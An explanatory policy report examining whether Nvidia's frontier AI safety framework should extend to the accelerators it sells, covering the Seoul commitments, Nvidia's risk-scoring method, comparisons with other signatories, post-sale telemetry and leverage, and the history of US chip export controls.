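# Should a chipmaker's safety commitments cover the computing power it sells?

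## What do Nvidia's safety commitments cover?

Nvidia is an American company that designs accelerators, which are chips that do the parallel arithmetic artificial intelligence runs on. Most of them are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type of chip first made to draw video-game images. Other companies buy Nvidia's accelerators by the thousand and install them in data centres, where they train their own AI models or rent the machines to others who do. Nvidia also builds AI models, but this is a much smaller part of its business. In February 2025 it signed voluntary commitments on severe AI risks, and it has published a paper explaining how it assesses such risks. The paper covers Nvidia's models but not its chips.

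To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts its training data well. Each adjustment consists of multiplications and additions, many of which can run at the same time. An accelerator does this work faster than an ordinary processor because it has thousands of arithmetic units rather than a few, even though each one is slower. People in the industry call this computing power "compute" and measure a training run by the number of operations it takes.

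Frontier models are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best now in existence. Anyone who wants to train one needs a great many chips, and Nvidia is the main seller. Companies and regulators often use a training run of 10^25 operations as a marker for a very large model. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so a single H100 would need 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years, to complete that run. Ten thousand of them working together would need about 29 days. Frontier models take well over 10^25 operations, and some developers now use clusters of 100,000 accelerators or more.

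### What the companies promised at Seoul

Nvidia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) online on 21 May 2024 with sixteen companies listed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung. Each company promised to publish, before the next summit in France, a safety framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its AI.

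*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) has eight numbered paragraphs. The first commits a signatory to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The second commits it to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The third and fourth cover what it will do to stay below those thresholds, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case. The other four cover investment in these methods, internal accountability, public transparency, and the role of outside checks.

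In the opening, the companies undertake to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", and the word "their" limits the commitments to each company's own models and systems. A closing definition limits them further to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A hall full of accelerators doesn't meet this definition, though an engineer might call it a system, because the definition depends on which tasks a system can perform and how well, and an accelerator with no model loaded on it performs none of them. So Nvidia doesn't break these commitments when it sells chips without asking what the buyer will train.

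But the commitments do address downstream use, which is what a buyer, or the buyer's own customer, does with a product after the supplier hands it over. Under the first paragraph, signatories should weigh the "foreseeable use and misuse" of their models. Every company on the list has therefore already accepted some concern for downstream use, at least for models.

Nvidia signed up a few days before the French summit, which was the deadline for publishing a framework. The UK government updated its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the four newcomers as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai.

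### Nvidia's framework

Nvidia published a paper within weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveys these frameworks, and the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already links to Nvidia's. The current version, which four Nvidia employees wrote, is headed "Applicable from August 2025". *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's existing process for judging the risk of its AI products would apply to a frontier model.

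Nvidia's commitments on frontier models did not yet apply to any of its own models because, according to its paper, frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". That statement depends on an unusual definition. The Seoul text defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the best existing models, while Nvidia's paper defines it as a general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Read literally, Nvidia's definition would exclude an Nvidia model that only matched the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

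Nvidia's models have become much larger since then. On 4 June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model with 550 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Nvidia (2026) called it "frontier-scale", which describes its size rather than its capability. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as Nvidia's largest model yet and among the best from any American developer, but with performance outside the top tier. On that evidence, "none under development" may still have been true in Nvidia's sense of "frontier". The next family, Nemotron 4, is due in early 2027, and Nvidia is advertising "frontier accuracy" for some of its tasks.

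The definition may matter less inside the company than it seems to, because Nvidia's procedure starts instead with a preliminary risk assessment. This places every model in one of the framework's five risk categories, from MR1 to MR5 ("MR" stands for model risk). Staff consider what the model is for, what it can do, and how far it acts on its own, then assign the highest category that any of these factors indicates.

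| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Who documents or approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, translation | Answers requests only | Engineers record test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent | Engineers record test results |
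| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers record results and safeguards, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Head of the business unit approves |
| MR5 | (no entry) | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, approves |

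A frontier model is rated MR5, but can drop to MR4 if Nvidia tests it for a narrow use and then technically restricts it to that use. Apart from the five levels, Simkin and colleagues list four hazards that frontier models in particular may present: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination at scale.

### Scoring a model

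The second stage, the detailed risk assessment, puts a number on each hazard. The formula is

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

and Nvidia spells it out as

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

The name "observability" is slightly confusing because a hazard scores higher when it is harder to observe. The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

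Simkin and colleagues give one example, a model that produces disinformation when a user feeds it a hostile prompt. They put the risk at 49 before any safeguards and at 5 afterwards, without showing the entries behind either number. In fact no combination of entries gives 49. The nearest possible score is 48, so the example is probably only there to show the layout. One set of entries that gives 48 and then 5 looks like this:

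| Entry | Possible points | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (very low) to 4 (high) | 4 | 1 |
| Duration | 0.5 (transient), 1 (intermittent), 2 (permanent) | 2 | 2 |
| Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual), 1 (rapid), 2 (instantaneous) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Detectability | 0.5 (easy to detect), 1 (hard), 2 (latent fault) | 2 | 1 |
| Predictability | 0.5 (localised), 1 (uniform), 2 (random) | 1 | 1 |
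| **Risk** | 1 to 64 | 4 × 4 × 3 = **48** | 1 × 2.5 × 2 = **5** |

Nvidia's three safeguards are a filter that blocks toxic prompts, which makes the hazard less frequent; a cap on how many requests a user can send, which slows its onset; and a hidden watermark in the model's output, which makes the disinformation easier to detect.

Most of the fall in the score comes from the filter, and somebody has to judge how good the filter is. If it only lowers the frequency from "high" to "medium", the final score is 15 instead of 5. Simkin and colleagues concede that the exact figure for a single risk offers little insight and recommend comparing models with each other. Oddly for a framework about severe risks, severity covers how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it arrives, but not how many people it hurts. The closest entry is "localised", which is listed under predictability. A nuisance and a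 catastrophe therefore get the same severity if both are permanent and instantaneous.

Nvidia is also not obliged to stop at any particular score. In the December 2025 edition of its survey, METR compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would require new safeguards, in nine of them, but not in Nvidia's. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, again not including Nvidia's, and eight had conditions for halting development, including Nvidia's. So even for models, Nvidia's paper has little on the thresholds called for in the second Seoul paragraph.

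Other companies share this weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on specifying how much risk it would tolerate.

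### Entering an order for chips

Suppose a customer orders 100,000 accelerators, each as fast as an H100. Together, they could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about three days. In three months, they could finish about thirty such runs, or one run thirty times as large. The order would probably contribute more to what AI will be able to do than most of the models in Nvidia's catalogue. How would the framework apply to such an order?

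An employee who tried to fill in the form for a chip order would get stuck at the first table. Under intended use, the buyer may have stated no industry, and "no intended industry" is MR1, the lowest level. Under autonomy there is nothing to enter, since a chip is not an agent. The capabilities listed are things like translation and molecule discovery, which an accelerator does not do until someone loads a model onto it. On a generous reading, the employee might tick "many undefined capabilities", which is MR5, the highest level. Since the highest level ticked decides the rating, every large order would then go to the AI ethics committee, which Nvidia can't have intended. The same order could be rated MR1 or MR5 depending on how the employee reads the categories, because they don't describe chips.

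The detailed assessment fits chips no better. Its first step is to identify the kind of product under review, and Simkin and colleagues list four kinds that Nvidia mainly provides: model files; containers, which package a model with the software it needs; web services that let people send requests to a model; and AI systems embedded in things like robots and vehicles. Chips are not on the list. A cluster probably wouldn't count as a "system" either, because Nvidia reserves that word for a set of components that delivers a complete function, typically with a clearly defined purpose. Nvidia doesn't treat even its own web services as normal systems, partly because they have no clearly defined intended use, and the intended use of a shipment of accelerators is even less defined.

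An employee who tried to apply the formula to a chip order anyway would first have to estimate the frequency of harm. Any harm would come from a model that another company has not trained yet, and would depend on that company's data, safety work and customers. How much of this Nvidia could find out depends on its control over chips after a sale. The safeguards do not carry over either, because prompt filters, watermarks and limits on requests all apply to a model. Nvidia stores the results of a finished assessment in a model card, the information sheet that accompanies a model, and a chip order has no model card.

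Accelerators, Nvidia's main product, appear once in the paper, and their only role in the company's account of frontier risk is as a safety tool. Thorough testing of a frontier model takes a lot of processing power, and Simkin and colleagues correctly point out that GPUs make such testing feasible on a large scale.

Nvidia also lists know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier establishes who a buyer is and what the purchase is for, among the ways to slow down a hazard. It intends them for "users with high output needs", meaning people who make heavy use of a model. Someone who sends an Nvidia model an unusual number of requests might therefore have to identify themselves. The paper contains no equivalent check for someone who buys the hardware to train their own model. Nvidia has duties of that kind under export-control law, but they are not part of its safety framework.

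Compute thresholds are rules that single out a model for scrutiny once its training has used more than a set number of operations. Simkin and colleagues admit that their three criteria have reliability problems, but call them "a more effective proxy for risk than relying on compute thresholds". That is a reasonable argument for finished models, because anyone holding one can look at what it does, and two models trained with the same compute can differ enormously in danger if one counts stock in a shop and the other designs molecules. But when a chip is sold, there is no model to look at, and the quantity of compute is one of the few facts available. By setting compute aside as a measure of risk, Nvidia gave up the easiest way to connect its framework to its sales.

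The paper promises regular review, but no newer version seems to have replaced the August 2025 text by early December 2026. Nvidia's other safety work in that time has still been about models and software. In September 2026 the company released a platform that, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026), is meant to prevent the sort of incidents that AI firms had disclosed in the preceding months. In October it published guidance with Microsoft on the risks businesses take on when they run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how Scale used that guidance to make Nemotron safer. On 1 December Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a framework for businesses to assess "model risk".

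### Other signatories that sell compute

Other companies on the Seoul list also supply other people's AI projects. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out accelerators through their cloud businesses, and Amazon and Google design their own. G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, runs data centres. Samsung makes memory chips that go into accelerators. If these companies' frameworks covered the models that customers train, Nvidia would be an outlier.

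Amazon's safety commitments do not appear to cover the computing power it sells. Amazon limits its framework to "frontier models developed by Amazon". The framework does mention Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator, as part of the secure environment in which developers train and run models. Amazon's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme under which companies describe their risk management, ties the framework to Nova, Amazon's family of models.

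Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers Microsoft's most advanced models and also some models built by other companies that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned, or trained further. Fine-tuning is substantial if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If that figure isn't known outside the developer, Microsoft assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the threshold at a third of that number. Microsoft therefore uses compute as a trigger, unlike Nvidia, but the trigger applies only to Microsoft's own work on a model. A customer's use of rented Microsoft machines to train a model from scratch does not count, and the framework treats the infrastructure as a means of protecting Microsoft's own models from theft.

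The passages METR quotes from Google's framework set out "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a frontier model or system may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The version METR quotes already covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, which is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google with adding both to its framework. These additions cover more of the risks a model could pose, but they do not extend the framework to customers' training runs on Google's chips.

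Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is less relevant here than any of these. Its five pages cover AI that runs on consumer electronics and do not address the chips Samsung sells to others. On its *AI Ethics* page, Samsung nevertheless counts the framework as fulfilling its Seoul pledge.

G42 comes closest to being an exception. Its safety framework refers to "its frontier AI models", like everyone else's, but in a separate plan G42 says it wants to "hardwire compliance and transparency into the compute layer itself". It offers the scheme as a model for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. This is a commitment about infrastructure from a company that sells access to it, which weakens any claim that such commitments make no sense. However, the plan is meant to reassure the American and Emirati governments that G42 follows the rules, which is quite different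 from judging how dangerous a customer's model might be.

The whole scheme shares this omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the frameworks as companies' plans to test, monitor and control "their most capable general-purpose models", and the Seoul text requires nothing more. This is reasonable when the company buying the chips has its own framework. When OpenAI buys accelerators, for example, its framework covers the models it trains on them, so the chipmaker's doesn't need to. But if the buyer has no framework, those models are not covered. Twenty companies have signed the commitments. By METR's count in December 2025, twelve had published a policy and two others, Samsung and IBM, had published similar documents, while the remaining six had published neither. Most companies that buy accelerators never signed, including DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that trained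 its V3 model on Nvidia chips.

Nvidia's framework still differs from those of the cloud companies in two ways. It uses a narrow definition of a frontier model, which Nvidia chose for itself, and it leaves out most of Nvidia's influence on the frontier. Google's framework excludes its cloud customers but covers the models with which Google itself advances AI, and much the same is true of Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia affects the frontier mostly by selling chips to the companies working on it, and its framework covers only its other activities. However, the cloud companies have less excuse than Nvidia for leaving out their customers, because they still have the machines in their own buildings while customers train on them, and a chipmaker usually does not.

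## What can a chipmaker know and control after a sale?

An accelerator usually passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia designs the chip and has it made, mainly by TSMC in Taiwan. Server makers such as Dell, Foxconn and Supermicro build the chips into racks of linked machines. A cloud company buys the racks and runs them in a data centre, and an AI laboratory rents them, often for years at a time. Nvidia knows its large customers fairly well and strongly influences who gets chips, but it knows much less about what people do with them.

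### From the factory to the training run

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest data centres, paid $60.1 billion of the data-centre total, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses paid the other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. This faster-growing group includes the neoclouds, whose main business is renting out accelerators. Nvidia has more checking to do on customers in this group than on one like Microsoft.

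AI laboratories often don't buy their chips directly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and reportedly rents them on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Nvidia's customer for those chips may therefore be Microsoft or Oracle.

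Nvidia still knows in general terms who the end users are. On its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), it named Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and three other developers that were rapidly adding compute. But it couldn't learn from its sales records which cluster OpenAI is using this month, or for what.

| Company | Buyer or user | Place | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Knows its direct customer and often the end customer of a large order | Knows the delivery address, if the order came to it directly | Knows what the customer chooses to tell it |
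| Server maker | Knows who ordered the servers | Knows where it delivered them | Knows the specification of the machines |
| Cloud company or neocloud | Knows which tenant signed the contract and pays | Knows exactly, because it runs the machines | Knows how many chips the tenant uses, for how long and how hard they work |
| AI laboratory | Knows its own staff and customers | Knows which data centre or region it rents in | Knows exactly |

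Nvidia's checks depend on customers telling the truth. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), describes a global team that evaluates potential sales and looks for red flags. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company now under suspicion, was sending chips to China. These checks mostly take place before delivery, and a buyer who passes them can later resell the machines or rent them to someone Nvidia doesn't know.

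### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the usual marker for a very large model. The H100's advertised peak for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is just under 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so developers typically get about 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14. The sum is then:

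10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations a second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

Newer chips do the same work in less time, so a developer needs fewer of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares accelerators by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and rates Google's TPU v7 at about 2.3 H100s. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, has about the same ratio. If developers get the same share of peak speed from a B200 as from an H100, about 12,600 B200s could replace 29,000 H100s, and they would fill 175 racks of 72. This is a rough figure because real performance can differ from the specification. Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is faster still, but it brought in only $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the October quarter, so most of what Nvidia sold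 was still older equipment (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

Nvidia would notice an order for 12,600 B200s but wouldn't find it unusual. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $500 million, less than half a percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had computing power equal to about 20 million H100s in May 2026. Our hypothetical run would use about 1/700 of that for 100 days. As the title indicates, frontier laboratories didn't use most of the total, so a big order is weak evidence that the buyer is about to train a frontier model. The buyer might instead want to run a chatbot or recommend videos.

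The run might also need no new order. A cloud company that bought 200,000 chips last year can rent 29,000 of them to a laboratory this year, and Nvidia would have a record only of the original sale. The laboratory could instead use fewer chips for longer, such as 10,000 H100s for 290 days.

Sales records are more useful for ruling out large training runs. A company with access to only 500 H100s would need nearly 16 years to finish the run. If Nvidia knew about all of a customer's chips, including rented ones, it could work out the largest model that customer could train in a given time, but not whether the customer was training one.

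### What the chips report back

By default, Nvidia seems to receive very little usage data from data centres. Operators can monitor their chips with Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, which runs diagnostics locally, as TechSpot explains. To send readings to Nvidia, a customer has to enrol in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia described the service as "opt-in, customer-installed" while developing it.

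Some of Nvidia's own computers may be exceptions. A user on the company's forum complained, in *DGX Dashboard sending usage data to NVidia by default?*, that a control panel shared usage data by default and turned the setting back on after the user switched it off. This is one person's report, and it doesn't establish what the data contained.

According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, an enrolled machine reports its public internet address and each chip's serial number, power draw, temperature and memory use to Nvidia. It also reports traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and the share of time the tensor cores are busy. Tensor cores multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in both training and running a model.

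With these readings from a whole cluster, Nvidia could probably tell a large training run from other work. During training, thousands of chips each process a slice of the data, then exchange results before any can start the next step. Their power draw and traffic therefore tend to rise and fall together, often every few seconds, for weeks. Chips running a model for users are less synchronised, and their load rises when people are awake. The model also produces text one piece at a time, which often leaves the tensor cores idle while data arrives from memory.

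The readings would also allow a rough estimate of the run's size. If 29,000 H100s worked at 40% of their peak for 100 days, they would perform about 10^26 operations. But a tensor core can count as busy without working at full speed, so an estimate based on busy time would tend to be too high.

This could go wrong in several ways. If the software took a reading only once a minute, it would miss a rhythm of a few seconds. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones, mixes training with ordinary use and would blur the pattern. A cluster training a language model could also look much like one training a model of proteins. The list consists of hardware readings and details of the machine, so Nvidia would not learn what data the developer used or whether the finished model was dangerous.

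Nvidia says it will use the service to gather "anonymous signals" about faults across its customers' machines and predict failures; it has not offered the service as a way to watch what customers train. Since the software reports serial numbers and internet addresses, the signals' anonymity must depend on what Nvidia does with the data afterwards. Converge Digest describes the service as read-only, which means Nvidia can't use it to change a chip's settings. Its weakness as a monitoring tool is that a developer with something to hide can choose not to enrol.

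### Nvidia's means of influence

Nvidia's strongest influence comes from deciding who gets scarce chips first. Manufacturing, packaging and memory supplies have struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia reserves this capacity long in advance. According to secwatch.observer's summary, its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and the first Vera Rubin racks went to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. A laboratory whose cloud company waits six months for the newest chips could fall behind its rivals. However, the threat of delay only works on customers who want more chips, and it would weaken if supply caught up with demand.

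Investment is a chipmaker's other strong means of control. Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). It has also promised to cover up to $118 billion of its partners' debts if they can't pay, including up to $105 billion for a data-centre project linked to OpenAI, according to a Chinese news report on the same results (界面, 2026, *英伟达披露最高1180亿美元担保敞口，其中1050亿美元涉及OpenAI数据中心项目*). Nvidia has not spent the money it guaranteed.

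An investor can set conditions before it pays, and chip suppliers have done so. When Anthropic was short of money in 2023, Google and Amazon invested billions on condition that it ran its models on their chips, according to the Chinese technology site 新智元's *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026). That condition was commercial, but a safety condition could work the same way. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion only in November 2025, and invested another $10 billion when Anthropic went public a year later. By then, Anthropic had built its systems around other chips, and the article's headline puts Nvidia's share of its compute at only 10%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI" in Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025), which somewhat overstated Nvidia's role at Anthropic.

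These investments also make it harder for Nvidia to turn down a sale. If it refused to supply OpenAI, it would damage a company it partly owns and might have to pay out on its guarantee.

Sales contracts are weaker, though Nvidia could do more with them. It could require a cloud company to check its customers, report when it moves chips, and refuse certain kinds of training. A company that broke these terms could lose its place in the queue for the next generation of chips. But a laboratory that rents the chips has its contract with the cloud company, so Nvidia's terms would bind the laboratory only if the cloud company passed them on. Nvidia would also need a way to detect breaches.

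Technical support matters most to customers with very large clusters, which break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run about once every three hours. A customer who lost access to Nvidia's engineers would probably lose more time to such faults. But the biggest laboratories have their own experts, so losing support would slow them down but not stop them.

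The software that runs Nvidia's chips gives it limited control over them after a sale. A chip needs a driver, the program through which an operating system uses it, and firmware, which is built into the device. Nvidia writes both. In 2021 it released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, whose driver detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released another driver that removed the limit. An owner can also avoid a new restriction by keeping an old driver, but will miss repairs and new features. Nvidia has much more control over chips it has not shipped yet, because it can build restrictions into their hardware and firmware.

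Licences are the weakest of these tools against someone determined to ignore them. But Nvidia has already shown that it is willing to restrict how customers use its products. Since 2017 its driver licence for GeForce gaming cards has forbidden most use in data centres, which pushes those customers towards more expensive chips. Nvidia could easily write a similar clause against some kinds of training. A large American cloud company would probably obey it, since Nvidia could sue, but a smuggler would not.

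### Where a refused buyer could go

Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). That still leaves a lot of compute that Nvidia has no say over. Epoch AI found that Google had the most AI compute of any company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs.

Google's TPUs are now the main alternative to Nvidia's chips for a large laboratory. According to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has tied roughly $400 billion of its $800 billion in compute commitments to them. OpenAI plans to buy them too, although Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Oracle will start renting out TPUs in 2027, so customers will no longer depend on Google and a few neoclouds for them. Parekh lists Amazon, AMD and Cerebras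 among OpenAI's other suppliers and notes that OpenAI designed a chip with Broadcom.

AMD sells GPUs to anyone, as Nvidia does, and in November 2026 it was starting to win over some cloud companies, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*. Huawei's Ascend chips are an option mainly for Chinese developers. Both are growing from a low base. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted research papers that mention each chip. In a year, AMD's total rose from 251 to 472 and the Huawei Ascend 910's rose from 137 to 213, while Nvidia remained far ahead. These counts are a poor guide to what companies use in private, but they indicate which chips most researchers know how to program.

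How much a refusal would hurt depends on the buyer. OpenAI could move some of its work to other chips, but it would have to adapt its software and compete for the same scarce memory and packaging, which might take a year or more. A start-up that needed a few hundred chips could still rent Nvidia's from a cloud company. To keep a developer away from its chips, Nvidia would need the cloud companies to refuse as well. The most important are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google and Amazon also supply chips they design to outside customers on a large scale, so they could profit from serving a developer that Nvidia had turned away.

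## Why has Nvidia opposed limits on where its chips can be sold?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China through export controls, laws that forbid sending certain goods to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls. Nvidia has designed chips that fit just inside the rules and lobbied against most attempts to tighten them. Its reasons mostly concern sales and competition between America and China, and few concern how safely people train models.

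### Chips designed to fit the rules

In August 2022 the American government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the A100, then its main accelerator, or the new H100. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule that, according to ABC News, restricted China's access to some of the most powerful chips used in AI and supercomputing.

A chip needed a licence if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. To score the arithmetic, BIS multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. BIS set the limit for data exchange at 600 gigabytes a second, which was the A100's speed.

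Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The company said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it. It then slowed the H100's link in the same way and sold the result as the H800.

The slower link inconvenienced Chinese developers but did not stop them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. Training took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

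In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for data exchange, which brought the A800 and H800 under the restrictions as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does arithmetic much more slowly. It scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which further restrictions would have applied to a chip of its density.

| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions a second) | Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
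|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.4 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 4.8 | By licence since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Not allowed |

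The H20 is a poor chip for training. A training run that uses 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need about 194,000 H20s to finish in the same time, if both chips worked at the same share of their peak speed. But memory speed matters more for running a finished model, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Chinese companies could therefore use the H20 to serve models to customers and to generate the many trial answers that reinforcement learning requires.

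### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip sales to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy as many chips as they liked. In most other countries, each country's ordinary buyers would share a cap equivalent to 50,000 advanced GPUs. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, and companies that met security standards could buy far more. China and other "countries of concern" remained cut off.

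If "advanced GPU" means an H100, a buyer with 1,700 of them would need nearly five years to finish a training run of 10^26 operations, while a buyer with a country's whole allowance of 50,000 could finish in about 58 days. So a large run would still have been possible in, say, India or Brazil, but the caps would have kept most of the biggest clusters in America and allied countries. The White House said it wanted to keep "frontier training at home".

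Nvidia objected immediately. In *NVIDIA Releases Statement on Biden Administration’s “AI Diffusion” Rule*, Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". He wrote that it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The point about gaming PCs is weak, because someone buying a few graphics cards is far below the rule's threshold of 1,700 advanced GPUs. His objection to a worldwide system of control is stronger, since the rule would have limited sales to many countries that nobody accused of helping China.

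The Trump administration agreed with Nvidia. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The government then negotiated with countries one at a time. In November 2025, for example, it allowed G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips.

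### The H20 ban

In April 2025 the US government extended its licence requirements for chip exports to China to cover the H20. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use. At a press conference in Taipei the next month, Huang called the export controls "a failure". He also told investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", as quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

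The American government changed its position in July, after months of lobbying by Nvidia and a meeting between Huang and President Trump. Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. But the Chinese government raised security concerns about the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

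### The GAIN AI Act

The next proposal in Congress, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The bill came from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

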